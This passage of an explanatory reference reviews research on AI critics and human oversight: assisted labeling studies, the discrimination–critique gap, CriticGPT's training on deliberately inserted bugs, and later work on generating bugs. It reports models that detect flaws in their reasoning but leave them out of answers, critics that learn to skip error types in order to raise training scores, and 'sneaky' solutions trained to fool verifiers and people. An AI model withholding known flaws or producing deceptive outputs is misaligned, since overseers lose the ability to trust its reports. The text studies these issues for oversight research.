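A later study of story summaries found a similar mix of real catches and false alarms. For *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) collected 96 model-written summaries of short stories posted on Reddit. Three annotators first checked each sentence without help. The researchers counted a summary as unfaithful if at least two annotators marked the same sentence as wrong, and called the error easy if all three marked it and hard if only two did.

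Three other people then judged the summaries using GPT-4's list of possible errors, and had to explain why they agreed or disagreed with each one. They recognized 76% of the summaries with hard errors as unfaithful. Three of the researchers, who read the stories without help, recognized only 52%. Both groups recognized 93% of the summaries with easy errors.

The published accuracy figures imply that the assisted readers also rejected 36 of the 61 summaries that the first annotators had accepted, while the researchers rejected 19. Some of the assisted readers' objections were correct. For example, only they noticed that nothing in the story supports one summary's claim that a rescue team was "about to leave". In another case, all three of GPT-4's suggestions were wrong, and one wrongly persuaded the readers that a character was not the victim of a curse.

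Unlike the 2022 comparison, this one was not controlled. The first annotators marked individual sentences, while the assisted readers judged whole summaries, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the result supports the concern that people who look through a list of suspected errors will find more real errors but also believe some false ones.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) could measure such mistakes more directly because it had reference labels. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, asked people to judge whether sentences written by Gemini were factually accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. Different groups saw different parts of this output.

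The study focused on 280 sentences that the fact-checker was least confident about. It was right about 60% of them, while unassisted people were right 69.3% of the time. Showing people search results and quotations raised their accuracy to 73.3%, and no other form of help produced a significant improvement. When the fact-checker's verdict was right, people who saw only this evidence were correct 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% without help. The evidence did not measurably reduce accuracy when the verdict was wrong.

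Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict made its help more persuasive. People were then correct about 85% of the time when the fact-checker was right, but did significantly worse than unassisted people when it was wrong. The two effects largely canceled out. Another group saw two opposing arguments, similar to a single-turn debate, which avoided the harm but brought no benefit.

The 2022 labelers saw claims and scores, which is closer to the persuasive form of help than to plain evidence. Saunders and colleagues also tried adding supporting quotations to the critiques, which saved labelers a little under a minute but did not help them find more flaws. Highlighting words shared by the critique and the passage saved almost as much time.

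The two projects differ too much for the DeepMind results to overturn the earlier ones. A critique of a summary points to something the labeler can look up in the passage, while the fact-checker judged claims about the world and was especially unreliable on the 280 sentences. The benefit of assistance also depended on the raters. In a later round, after the pool of raters had gained more practice, unassisted accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Jain and colleagues found that the evidence no longer helped on the difficult sentences, and that showing the complete output with the fact-checker's confidence made people less accurate than they were without help.

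## Do models recognize flaws that they do not point out?

In 2022, OpenAI concluded that its models recognized some flaws in summaries that they "can't or don't articulate." The models were better at telling that a summary was flawed than at writing a critique that named the flaw, and the gap was about the same for larger models. Later work supports a weaker claim. A model can reject an answer by luck or for a wrong reason, so a correct rejection does not prove that it has an explanation to give. The clearest cases come from reasoning models, which sometimes note a problem in their written reasoning but leave it out of the final answer.

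### Three abilities and the gaps between them

Saunders and colleagues compared three abilities: generating an answer, discriminating between good and poor answers, and critiquing an answer by naming a flaw. They expected discrimination to be at least as easy as generation on many tasks, because checking a solution is often easier than finding one. The size of this gap depends on the task. A hash function, for example, turns any text into a short scrambled code. Checking a code takes as much work as computing it, so that task has no gap. The gap is huge when the task is to recover a text from its code, which is extremely hard, because anyone can check a proposed text by running the function.

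They also expected discrimination to be at least as easy as critique. People can tell cats from dogs at a glance but would struggle to explain why a particular photo of a cat does not show a dog. The discrimination–critique gap measures this difference between recognizing and explaining. Neither generation nor critique is obviously easier than the other. Criticizing a weak plot is easier than writing a good story, but someone who can smile well for a camera may be unable to explain why another person's smile looks false.

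If a model discriminates better than it generates, developers can improve its answers by filtering them. If it critiques better than it generates, people can use its critiques to check its answers. If it doesn't, the model may produce some good answers without being able to explain why another answer is worse, and training on critiques will not discourage that worse answer.

The discrimination–critique gap matters most for oversight, because it concerns flaws that a model can detect but does not point out to its supervisor. OpenAI considered the gap particularly important for models that might try to mislead people or hide information. If a critic could explain every flaw it detects, people could catch misleading answers they would otherwise miss.

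Discriminator scores detect more flaws than critiques do, so a developer could train directly on the scores instead. But a discriminator learns from human labels. If nobody knows about a common kind of security hole, labelers will mark vulnerable programs as safe, and the discriminator will learn to do the same. A critic might still describe the hole in a way that a labeler can confirm. Saunders and colleagues also warned that a discriminator trained on mistaken labels may favor misleading answers, so choosing answers by its scores would make the problem worse.

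### Choosing between two answers

An answer, a score and a critique are different kinds of output. To compare them, the researchers used discrimination and critique separately to choose between two answers to the same question.

To measure discrimination, the researchers kept the answer with the lower critiqueability score, which is the model's estimated probability that an answer contains a flaw. To measure critique, they had the model write one critique of each answer. A labeler judged whether each critique was valid and how severe the flaw was, and the researchers kept the answer with the less severe valid criticism. An invalid critique did not count against an answer. The baseline for generation was the average quality of a single answer.

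Labelers then assessed the chosen answers. The measures included a rating from 1 to 7, the share of answers in which labelers found no flaw, and the win rate against the first answer drawn.

A perfect selector ties with itself whenever it keeps the first answer, which happens with probability 1/N if no two of the N answers are equally good. Its win rate is therefore:

win rate = (1/N) × 1/2 + (1 − 1/N) × 1 = 1 − 1/(2N)

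With N = 2, this gives 75%. A selector that chooses at random wins 50% of the time, and one that picks the better of two answers with probability p has a win rate of 1/4 + p/2. An accuracy of 80% therefore gives a win rate of 65%. Differences in win rate are half as large as the corresponding differences in accuracy, so a five-point gap in these results reflects a ten-point gap in accuracy.

The ceiling is lower when answers are either right or wrong, because two answers are often both right or both wrong. If a model is right half the time, always picking the better of two independent answers raises its accuracy to 75% but its win rate to only 62.5%.

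Saunders and colleagues had good reasons to make discriminators choose between answers to the same question instead of measuring plain accuracy. Larger models wrote fewer flawed answers, which would have made accuracy hard to compare across model sizes. A discriminator could also score well on a mixed set of questions just by recognizing which ones are hard, but that doesn't help it choose between answers to the same question.

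### A gap that did not shrink

On summaries, choosing an answer by discrimination or by critique gave better results than choosing at random, and both advantages may have grown slightly with model size. Discrimination worked better than critique by about the same amount at every size, even though larger models wrote better critiques.

On the synthetic tasks, where a program could check both answers and critiques, discrimination was ahead of critique on 3-SAT, a task about logical formulas, but behind on addition, on the reading test RACE and, according to an appendix, on alphabetizing. The gap may have moved in critique's favor on most of these tasks as models grew. On RACE it moved the other way, although critique there was already close to perfect selection. Saunders and colleagues concluded that the gap depends on the task and that it was unclear whether anyone could close it in general.

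The summary results, unlike the synthetic ones, depend on labelers' judgments of which summaries were better, and the experiment with planted flaws showed how much labelers can overlook. The discriminator was trained on labels from the same pool of people, so if they consistently miss certain flaws, it will tend to miss them too, and the test will not count this as a mistake. Some of the discriminator's lead over critique could therefore come from agreeing with labelers rather than from detecting more real flaws.

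### How a guess can beat a discriminator

A model could do better at stating a flaw than at telling that one exists because the test gave critique more information. Discrimination relied only on the model's score, while critique also used the verdict of a person or program that checked each claim.

A simple example shows how much this can help. A model receives two answer sheets for a RACE passage with two multiple-choice questions. One sheet is correct and the other has one wrong answer, but the model cannot tell which is which, so its discriminator is right half of the time. The model then writes a random critique of each sheet, naming one of the two questions and proposing one of the three options not marked on the sheet. Of the six possible critiques of the flawed sheet, one exposes the mistake, and the checking program confirms it. No critique of the correct sheet can succeed. If neither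 critique succeeds, the model picks a sheet at random. The random critiques therefore find the correct sheet 1/6 + 5/6 × 1/2, or about 58%, of the time.

Saunders and colleagues described this as a bit of search against the ground truth. It is an advantage of keeping a person in the loop, but because of it, a reversed gap does not show that a model can explain everything it detects. They suspected, but did not test, that critique would fall behind discrimination on these tasks if the model had to judge its own critiques. They also expected the advantage to fade in very large models, which should learn to predict whether a person will accept a critique.

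Critique could still outperform a single score for other reasons. Writing down a suspected flaw may help a model work out whether the answer is wrong, and it uses more computation than producing a score.

In the main test on summaries, labelers also checked the critiques, so critique had the same kind of help there and still did worse. The extra information therefore cannot explain the positive gap.

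### Would more critiques close the gap?

The comparison is somewhat biased against the critic because a single critique identifies one flaw, while a critiqueability score reflects the whole answer. The researchers therefore tried giving the critic eight attempts. They also tried replacing the labeler's judgment with the helpfulness score, the model's estimated probability that a critique is valid and useful.

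| Critiques of each answer | Who or what judges them | Result on summaries |
|---|---|---|
| One | Labeler | Worse than the discriminator |
| The best of eight by helpfulness score | Labeler | Better than one critique |
| All eight | Labeler | Better still, but apparently worse than the discriminator |
| One | Helpfulness score | About as good as one critique judged by a labeler |
| The best of eight by helpfulness score | Helpfulness score | No clear gain, with noisy results |

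The improvement with eight critiques suggests that part of the original gap came from allowing the model only one attempt. The remaining gap is harder to explain this way, because a labeler who sees eight critiques has a good chance of seeing any flaw that the model can state.

Critiques also became less reliable when the researchers used them to choose among more answers. Choosing from four worked better than choosing from two, but choosing from eight may have been worse than choosing from four. More answers mean more chances to pick one with flaws that the critic doesn't point out. This is a concern for training, where a model tries out far more than eight answers.

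### A test of two-step debate

Saunders and colleagues also tested how well a debate that stops after one objection would work as a training signal, without training a model on it.

The researchers used the pairs of honest and misleading summaries that labelers had written for the assistance experiment. The largest model scored each summary in two ways, by its critiqueability and by the highest helpfulness score among several critiques of it. The researchers then measured how often each method picked the honest summary.

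Helpfulness became more accurate with more critiques, but it stayed below critiqueability and seemed to level off there. On this task, a simple two-step debate would probably work worse than ordinary RLHF. This test is cleaner than the main comparison because the misleading summaries were designed to mislead, whether or not anyone noticed, and because no labeler gave the critiques extra help.

This is still not a fair test of debate in general. A helpfulness score does not measure severity, so a correct complaint about a misspelled word in the honest summary could outscore a critique of a false claim in the misleading one. The researchers expected a model trained to predict severity to do better. They also noted that labelers' mistakes on summaries may come mostly from occasional carelessness, which a discriminator can average out with enough data. Debate should help more on tasks where people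 make the same mistake every time, because more labels from them would not correct the discriminator.

Recursive reward modeling depends less on a reliable helpfulness score, because a person reads several critiques and can ignore the bad ones. That may be why critiques helped labelers in the same project but worked poorly as an automatic signal.

### Bugs that the discriminator missed

For the CriticGPT project, McAleese and colleagues trained discriminators to judge whether a labeler had inserted a bug into a program. They wanted to measure the discrimination–critique gap and to make sure the inserted bugs could not be detected from some trivial sign. To make the discriminators as accurate as possible on this task, they added good and bad code from many other sources to the training data and adjusted the mix. Small models did poorly, and accuracy improved smoothly with scale.

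The discriminators' scores were poor predictors of how well the critics would do. In the 10% of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. Critics should rarely find a bug that a strong discriminator has missed if the discriminator captures all of a model's knowledge about a program's flaws. McAleese and colleagues therefore tentatively concluded that training a discriminator is not enough to extract a model's knowledge, and they left the gap to future work.

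The 2022 framework used the discriminator to estimate how many flaws a model could detect, and the critic to find out how many of those it reported. The 2024 result shows that the discriminator's estimate can be too low. A critic that matches the discriminator may therefore still leave out flaws that the model could detect in some other way, so closing the measured gap between the two would be less reassuring than it seemed in 2022.

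However, McAleese and colleagues selected these cases because the discriminator had failed on them. This favors the critics, so the 54% does not show that the gap is small or reversed. The important figure for oversight is how often critics miss a bug that the discriminator detects. The models were also trained differently. The critics had learned to write critiques and could write at length about a program, while the discriminator gave a single score. Some of the difference may therefore reflect extra computation rather than extra knowledge.

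### Does detecting a flaw mean knowing what it is?

A discriminator can be right without having identified any flaw. Saunders and colleagues gave the example of one that recognizes a labeler's writing style and has learned that this person's answers tend to be criticized. It would often choose the better summary but could not tell a supervisor what was wrong with the other one. They expected such cues to make the gap between discrimination and critique harder to close on realistic tasks than on synthetic ones, where style does not indicate which answer is flawed.

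Other flaws may be real but impossible to put into words. A model might combine hundreds of weak signs that a program is unreliable, none of which would convince a reviewer on its own. Saunders and colleagues acknowledged that their approach cannot reveal such flaws, and that this may be a core difficulty of aligning AI. McAleese and colleagues raised a related concern that bugs in real software can be spread over many lines and be hard to locate or explain, but they did not investigate such bugs.

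OpenAI's phrase "can't or don't" covers two different problems. If a model could explain a flaw but doesn't, better training or a better prompt may fix this. If it can't, asking for more critiques will only lead it to give no explanation or make one up.

### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

More recent tests check a critique's explanation as well as its verdict. *RealCritic* (2025) pointed out that an earlier benchmark counted a critique as good whenever it correctly judged the answer right or wrong, so a poor critique could pass if its verdict happened to be correct.

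The most detailed figures come from mathematics. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to judge 888 model-written proofs in which experts had marked the errors. Another model compared each model's explanation of its judgment with the experts' analysis, and its grades agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time. The table shows five of the 11 models, and its last column is the fourth column divided by the third.

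| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Rejected with a sound explanation | Share of correct rejections with a sound explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest setting) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% | 92% |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 95.2% | 38.7% | 30.7% | 79% |

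Across all 11 models, the share of invalid proofs rejected fell by an average of 12.3 percentage points when rejections counted only if the explanation was also sound. This drop resembles the gap on summaries, but it does not necessarily mean that the models recognized flaws they did not point out. GPT-5.5 also rejected about a fifth of the valid proofs, nearly always because it treated harmless omissions or choices of notation as serious errors. The same strictness must sometimes lead it to reject an invalid proof for a trivial reason without finding the actual flaw.

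Strictness is only part of the explanation. Intern-S2-Preview-35B accepted almost every valid proof, yet about a fifth of its correct rejections still lacked a sound explanation. In those cases, the model may have detected a real problem but been unable to state it, or it may have seen a different problem that wasn't there, and the scores can't be used to tell which.

For code, luck seems to explain more of the correct verdicts. In *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026) gave four models 64 functions with a security flaw, along with the repaired versions. Each flaw was a use-after-free, in which a program uses memory after releasing it. The models' verdicts were right 46 to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The models identified the correct type of flaw in 3 to 16% of cases. Many of the correct verdicts must therefore have been guesses.

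In one example, the model gave the wrong reason for a real bug. The program releases a cache entry and then logs the entry's name, which is the bug. The model correctly reported a use-after-free, but it relied on an outdated comment and blamed an earlier, harmless line. A developer who followed this explanation would fix the wrong line and leave the bug in place.

The quality of explanations can also differ between models from the same developer. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had models choose the better of two answers, one of which contained a planted error. On a set of 245 hard items, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an adequate reason for 83.3% of its correct choices, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash did so for 44.4%. This contrasts with the constant gap found in 2022, but one pair of models cannot establish a trend. The test also failed explanations that only restated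 the verdict, so a low score can mean that a model's explanations were vague rather than wrong.

Training can improve explanations. When Shao and colleagues rewarded their proof critic for reporting real problems as well as for giving the right grade, the average quality of its analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1, while its grades stayed equally accurate. The same model supplied the reward and measured the improvement, so the true gain may be smaller. Kong and colleagues found that a similar reward also improved verdicts. On 94 proofs kept out of training, their model rejected 72.1% of the invalid ones when trained with the reward for explanations and 67.3% when trained without it. If that difference holds up in larger tests, learning to explain flaws helps a model detect them, and the two abilities are less separate than the 2022 framework suggests.

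### Flaws that appear in the reasoning but not in the answer

Reasoning models allow a more direct test, because researchers can read what a model wrote before it answered. *MMPCBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 3,146 questions with flaws, such as a missing image or text that contradicted the picture, without instructions to look for problems.

Five reasoning models noted the flaw while reasoning 47% of the time on average, but only 28% of their final answers mentioned it. On average, the models left 46% of the flaws they detected out of their answers, ranging from 28% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 68% for Doubao-Seed-1.6-vision. They detected flaws at similar rates but differed much more in how often they told the user. When they did mention a flaw in the answer, they usually diagnosed it a little less precisely than in their reasoning.

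Reasoning that mentions a flaw missing from the answer is much stronger evidence of unreported flaws than a discriminator's score, because the model has already put the problem into words. It does not show that the model intended to hide anything. The researchers attribute the omissions to a tendency to comply with the request, and they also counted an answer as a failure if it corrected the flaw without mentioning it. A supervisor who can read the reasoning can also recover the missing information, which is not possible from a critiqueability score alone.

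*Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025) found that models, including reasoning models, pointed out false premises substantially more often when told to check for errors. Without that instruction, OpenAI's o4-mini flagged only 4% of the flawed premises.

When a model mentions a problem, it can usually identify the cause. In *RPCBench*, Chen, Wu and Chang (2026) gave 11 models recommendation requests that rested on a faulty premise, such as a request for a large-print book when the catalog did not list print sizes. The models pointed out the problem in about half of their answers on average. In those answers, they scored 0.84 out of 1 for locating its cause.

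These tests concern flawed questions rather than flawed answers, and failing to mention a problem unprompted is easier to fix than being unable to explain it. The researchers had the 2022 critics write a critique of every answer, so a lack of prompting cannot explain the gap on summaries.

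## How was CriticGPT trained to find bugs in code?

OpenAI trained CriticGPT largely on programs that labelers had broken on purpose. A labeler inserted a subtle bug into a program written by ChatGPT, a step McAleese and colleagues call tampering, then described the bug and ranked several critiques of the altered program. OpenAI used these rankings to train the critic with RLHF. Because the labelers knew of at least one real bug in each altered program, they could judge critiques of it more consistently. But people insert different bugs from the ones models produce by accident, and CriticGPT learned to leave out many types of error that labelers rarely inserted.

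### What changed after 2022

| | Summary critics (2022) | CriticGPT (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Training method | Imitation of labelers' critiques | RLHF, based on labelers' rankings of critiques |
| Pretrained model | GPT-3 style | GPT-4 family |
| Answers to criticize | Mostly summaries and answers about short texts | Python code written by ChatGPT |
| Flaws in the training data | Mostly the model's own mistakes | Mostly bugs that labelers inserted |
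| Form of a critique | One flaw | Quoted lines of code, each with a comment |

The new training method only requires labelers to recognize a good critique, not write one, so the critic can get a high score for spotting something they would have missed. It can also get a high score for a false claim that sounds convincing, so the method depends on labelers being able to check its claims.

Planted flaws, which Saunders and colleagues had used for testing, also became the main training material for CriticGPT in 2024.

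Almost all the questions and answers came from data OpenAI collected to train ChatGPT. The researchers kept answers in which at least half the lines were Python, extracted the largest block of code from each, and discarded the surrounding text.

McAleese and colleagues gave three reasons for choosing code. OpenAI planned to build an AI research assistant to do much of its alignment work, which would involve a lot of programming. Better code would also be useful immediately, since people already used language models to write software, and insecure code can compromise the systems that run it. Finally, code is more objective than open-ended conversation, so it is somewhat easier to tell whether a reported problem is real and important.

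Leike, who had argued for using both code and tampered data, qualified the last point in his 2023 interview with Filan. He said people usually describe the program they want in ordinary language, and the description is often so vague that it can be unclear whether something is a bug.

### Inserting a bug

The paper illustrates the procedure with the list bug from the beginning of this reference:

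1. The labeler receives a question and ChatGPT's answer. Here the user wants a Python function that makes a list of n lists.
2. The labeler edits the code to add a bug. The new line is `return [[]] * n`.
3. The labeler describes the bug as if they had found it while reviewing someone else's code. The description quotes the line and explains that editing any element changes all the lists.
4. The labeler runs a critic on the altered program. If the critic finds the bug, the labeler tries a trickier one. If not, the labeler submits it.

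The actual rule in step 4 was more lenient than the illustration. A bug qualified if the critic missed it in at least one of three critiques, and OpenAI did not strictly enforce even this. The check still made the bugs noticeably subtler to both critics and the researchers. Twice during the project, OpenAI replaced the critic that labelers had to beat. Much of the training data contains bugs chosen to get past ChatGPT, and much contains bugs chosen to get past an early version of CriticGPT.

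The rule removes obvious bugs but keeps many that the critic usually finds. If the critic catches a bug with probability p on each attempt, and the three attempts are independent, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − p³. A bug that the critic catches half of the time has an 87.5% chance of passing, and one that it catches 90% of the time has a 27% chance.

Bugs that the critic sometimes catches and sometimes misses are probably useful for training, because reinforcement learning works by comparing a model's better attempts with its worse ones. If the critic never catches a bug, none of its critiques can earn a reward for catching it.

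### Ranking the critiques

The same labeler then compared four critiques of the altered program. Three came from models, and the fourth, which the researchers called the gold critique, consisted of the labeler's own bug descriptions. In the illustration, the only complaint in one critique is that the name `n_lists` is not very descriptive, while another critique identifies the line with the inserted bug.

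Labelers rated each critique from 1 to 7 on six questions:

| Question | Meaning of 1 | Meaning of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Did it point out the inserted bug? | Definitely missed | Definitely included |
| Did it miss any clear and severe problems? | Missing problems | All problems mentioned |
| Does it contain a nitpick? | No | Yes |
| Does it contain a hallucinated bug? | No | Yes |
| How concise is it? | Very wordy | Very concise |
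| How good is it relative to the others? | The worst | The best |

If a program had several inserted bugs, labelers answered the first question separately for each. They also explained their ratings in writing. More experienced labelers reviewed randomly chosen tasks, including 14% of the median labeler's work.

Raters answer separate questions because a critique can be good in one way and bad in another. Suppose one critique correctly describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim, while another makes only two minor complaints, both true. The first is arguably more useful despite its error. A single rating wouldn't show why a rater preferred one to the other.

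Only the question about the inserted bug has an answer that the labeler knows in advance, and it doesn't cover bugs that were already in the code. The program in the illustration has a second function, `reverse_list`, which returns `input_list[:-1:]`. In Python, this drops the last item instead of reversing the list. It may be just a slip in the drawing, but if ChatGPT had written it, the program would have had a bug before the labeler touched it. A critique that reported only this bug would be right but would get the lowest score on the first question. It could earn some credit on the other questions, but only if the labeler checked the claim.

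Labelers also tended to overrate their own critiques, which typically scored lower when other people rated them. Occasionally, though, labelers judged a model's critique more helpful or comprehensive than their own.

### From rankings to a trained critic

The reward model learned to predict the labelers' overall rankings. The researchers used the labelers' answers to the other questions to evaluate critics, not to train the reward model directly. They instructed labelers to prefer critiques that were accurate, comprehensive and concise, and that avoided nitpicks. Each labeler therefore had to decide how much a hallucinated bug should count against finding a real one, and the reward model learned the average of those judgments.

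OpenAI then trained the critic with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much any single update can change the model. Every prompt at this stage asked for a critique. After training, CriticGPT can use a search guided by the reward model to write longer critiques.

The researchers kept CriticGPT's training close to ChatGPT's to find out how much the critique training itself contributed. Both models started from the same checkpoint, a saved state of the pretrained model, but CriticGPT received less fine-tuning. The researchers trained its reward model on all the critique comparisons and as much of ChatGPT's comparison data as their computing budget allowed.

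Labelers produced the critique data over several months, while the researchers tried many models of different sizes. The table gives its size in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model processes:

| | Unmodified programs | Tampered programs |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, total | 528,000 | 798,900 |
| Answers, total | 1.8 million | 2.9 million |
| Model critiques, total | 5.2 million | 6.8 million |
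| Labelers' critiques, total | None | 916,000 |
| Average answer | 313 | 396 |
| Average model critique | 226 | 310 |
| Average labeler's critique | None | 126 |

Dividing the totals by the averages gives about 5,700 unmodified programs and 7,300 tampered ones, a small dataset compared with the 33,000 prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model. It also gives about four model critiques per unmodified program and three per tampered one. This is consistent with labelers comparing four critiques per program, including the labeler's own when the program had been tampered with.

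By this count, about 56% of the training programs had been tampered with, so CriticGPT was also trained on thousands of programs without a known bug. McAleese and colleagues, however, say that the large majority of the training data came from tampering.

### Why a known bug helps

The researchers expected several problems with training the critic only on unmodified answers. Labelers might prefer a critique for its style, be unable to check an obscure claim, or fail to notice that every critique had missed something important. Many answers also have no serious flaw, so comparing critiques of them teaches the critic little about finding one.

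Tampering gives the labeler a serious bug to look for in each critique. An existing collection of bugs would do this too, but its programs would look less like ChatGPT's than tampered programs do, since ChatGPT wrote most of the code in those.

McAleese and colleagues had different people rate the same critiques to test whether labelers were more consistent when the bug was known. When a bug had been inserted into the program, labelers agreed much more about whether a critique had caught it than about whether the critique was comprehensive, contained a nitpick or hallucinated a problem.

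Labelers also agreed significantly more about which of two critiques was better overall when they judged tampered programs with a description of the bug. On ordinary ChatGPT programs with low ratings, where the form gave no description, two labelers often preferred different critiques. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the description, because the programs differed too. Inserted bugs tend to be severe, and it is easier to agree on the value of catching a severe bug.

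To see whether tampering also produced better critics, the researchers trained some on unmodified programs only. These critics were much worse at finding both inserted and naturally occurring bugs. McAleese and colleagues suspected that disagreements among the labelers had made the reward model worse, and that the critic was poorly trained as a result.

The result suggests that tampering helped, but GPT-4 did the grading instead of people, and the researchers tested only the amount of computation available to them. Leaving out the tampered programs also removes more than half of the dataset unless something replaces them, so some of the drop in performance may come from having less data. The drop on naturally occurring bugs is the most informative finding because it suggests that training on inserted bugs helped the critics find real ones.

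The researchers also trained a version of ChatGPT on its usual data, with an amount of training closer to CriticGPT's. CriticGPT still had higher precision and recall than this version on naturally occurring bugs, even without the search.

### How inserted bugs differ from natural ones

McAleese and colleagues tested their critics on two sets of programs. One contained inserted bugs that they had kept out of training. The other contained "detected" bugs, which were mistakes ChatGPT had made itself. A labeler doing ordinary work on ChatGPT had already given each of these answers a low score and clearly described the problem.

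| | Inserted bugs | Detected bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A labeler's edit | ChatGPT |
| Difficulty for people | Harder to spot | Easier to spot |
| Severity | Higher on average | Lower on average |
| Similarity to the training data | High | Lower |

The bugs that matter most for training chat models are the ones that models write and labelers overlook. Neither set represents these bugs. Inserted bugs are subtle but artificial, while detected bugs are natural but easier to find than average, because somebody has already caught them.

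The mismatch affected what CriticGPT learned. Compared with ChatGPT, the version without the search did better on inserted bugs than on detected ones. The researchers found that it had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. This is a reasonable way to raise its score during training, since a comment about a type of problem that labelers seldom insert is less likely to match the known bug. But in use, the critic can miss the kinds of mistakes that labelers did not think to insert.

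Tampering also favors mistakes that a labeler can insert with a small edit and explain in a short comment. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), the post that announced CriticGPT, describes errors spread across an answer as a problem for future work.

Later tests show that artificial bugs can make AI reviewers seem better at finding bugs than they are. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) had 12 models review the same hardware designs with either a real bug, made by a language model, or an artificial one, made by a small mechanical edit such as swapping an operator. The reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 artificial ones, probably because an artificial bug changes one visible symbol, while a real one is part of plausible-looking code written by a model.

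The difference was far larger in *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), which compared five models as reviewers of proposed code changes. Their F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.847 on artificial bugs to 0.066 on real ones. The artificial bugs were short, of familiar types, and came one at a time. Four of the models found none of the bugs that slow a program down, because spotting them requires knowing how much data the program will handle, which the proposed change doesn't show.

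These artificial bugs were easier than real ones, while the bugs that OpenAI's labelers inserted for CriticGPT were harder for people than the detected ones. These results are compatible because the labelers had to keep trying until a critic missed the bug, whereas mechanical edits aren't tested this way. Adversarial collection can therefore make artificial bugs harder without necessarily making them more like real ones.

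Who wrote the surrounding code may also matter. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) tested a later OpenAI code reviewer on problems that people had already confirmed. The reviewer found a larger share of these problems in code written by people than in code written by OpenAI's coding model.

### Letting models insert the bugs

McAleese and colleagues proposed training models to insert the bugs, hoping these would look more like a model's usual mistakes. Leike had made the same argument to Filan a year earlier, saying that flaws inserted by AI systems would be "a more honest distribution" of what such systems produce.

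Within weeks of the CriticGPT paper, OpenAI published an early example of models producing the flaws. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model to solve grade-school math problems in two roles. They rewarded it in the "helpful" role for correct solutions that convinced a smaller model, the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that convinced the verifier. The verifier was trained to tell the two kinds apart. Over several rounds, the sneaky solutions became subtler and human judges became worse at spotting them. The experiment showed that training can make a model's planted errors harder for people to find, although the verifier only estimated whether a solution was correct and did not write critiques.

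Other researchers have since used planted errors to train critics, though not for code. *Critic-V* (2024) started with correct answers to questions about images and automatically inserted one to five false details. It scored each critique by how closely the errors listed in it matched the inserted ones, so missed errors and false alarms both lowered the score.

*SPC* (2025) comes closer to what McAleese and colleagues had in mind, because the model that inserts the errors is trained to do so. It takes one step of a correct solution to a reasoning problem and turns it into a wrong one, which a critic must catch. Another model checks that the change makes the right answer harder to reach by completing the solution many times from each version. The researchers kept a pair only if the original step led to the right answer at least 75% of the time and the altered step never did. This check replaces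 the labeler's judgment that the flaw is real, but it works only for problems with a known answer.

Much of the recent work on code trains models to repair bugs instead of writing critiques. It is still relevant because the researchers also had to get a model to produce realistic bugs. Simply asking for them works badly. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), one model both inserted and repaired bugs, and when simply asked for bugs, it made superficial one-line changes. The researchers got harder bugs by reusing the model's failed repairs as new ones.

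Bugs that a model makes by accident seem to be better training material than bugs it inserts on purpose. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) told a coding agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 either to insert a bug into existing software or to add a feature, and kept the result whenever it broke one of the software's tests. The deliberate bugs were concentrated in a few types, including mistakes about copying and changing shared data, the type that the list bug belongs to. The accidental bugs were spread more evenly, much like bugs in real projects.

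| | Deliberate bugs | Accidental bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Files changed, on average | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| Net lines added, on average | 12 | 416 |
| Repaired by Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.6% | 41.4% |
| Repaired by GPT-5 | 67.8% | 53.4% |
| Repaired by GPT-4o | 13.4% | 18.5% |

The accidental bugs were harder than the deliberate ones for the two stronger models, but not for GPT-4o. A repair model trained on accidental bugs did 2% better than one trained on deliberate bugs, even though it had about half as many examples. The accidental bugs also include the scattered mistakes that CriticGPT's training data lacked.

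*SWE-Synth* (2025) used accidental mistakes on a smaller scale. It removed the bodies of existing functions, had a model rewrite them, and kept versions that failed the tests. One rewritten function left out the code for handling invalid input. Some of the bugs needed fixes in several places.

Training a model to insert difficult bugs can also make the bugs less realistic, as Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*. They rewarded a model for inserting bugs that broke a test and that the same model, in its repair role, could fix in some attempts but not all. This automates OpenAI's requirement that the critic sometimes miss the bug. The bugs became harder, but as training went on, the model got worse at repairing bugs that people had made.

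Their solution was to keep a collection of 900 reference bugs from people and from models that had tried to solve the tasks normally. The model earned extra reward for bugs that resembled these, and it also practiced repairing the reference bugs. The average repair rate was 7 percentage points higher than in training without the collection, with gains of 11 points on bugs from models and 3.4 on bugs that people had made or edited. This suggests that a tampering model for critics would also need real mistakes to keep its bugs realistic.

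*SWE-growth* (2026) gets those mistakes from the model being trained. It collects tasks that a repair model failed to solve and uses that model's attempts to teach another model which bugs to insert next. A program then runs the altered code and discards bugs that fail its checks.

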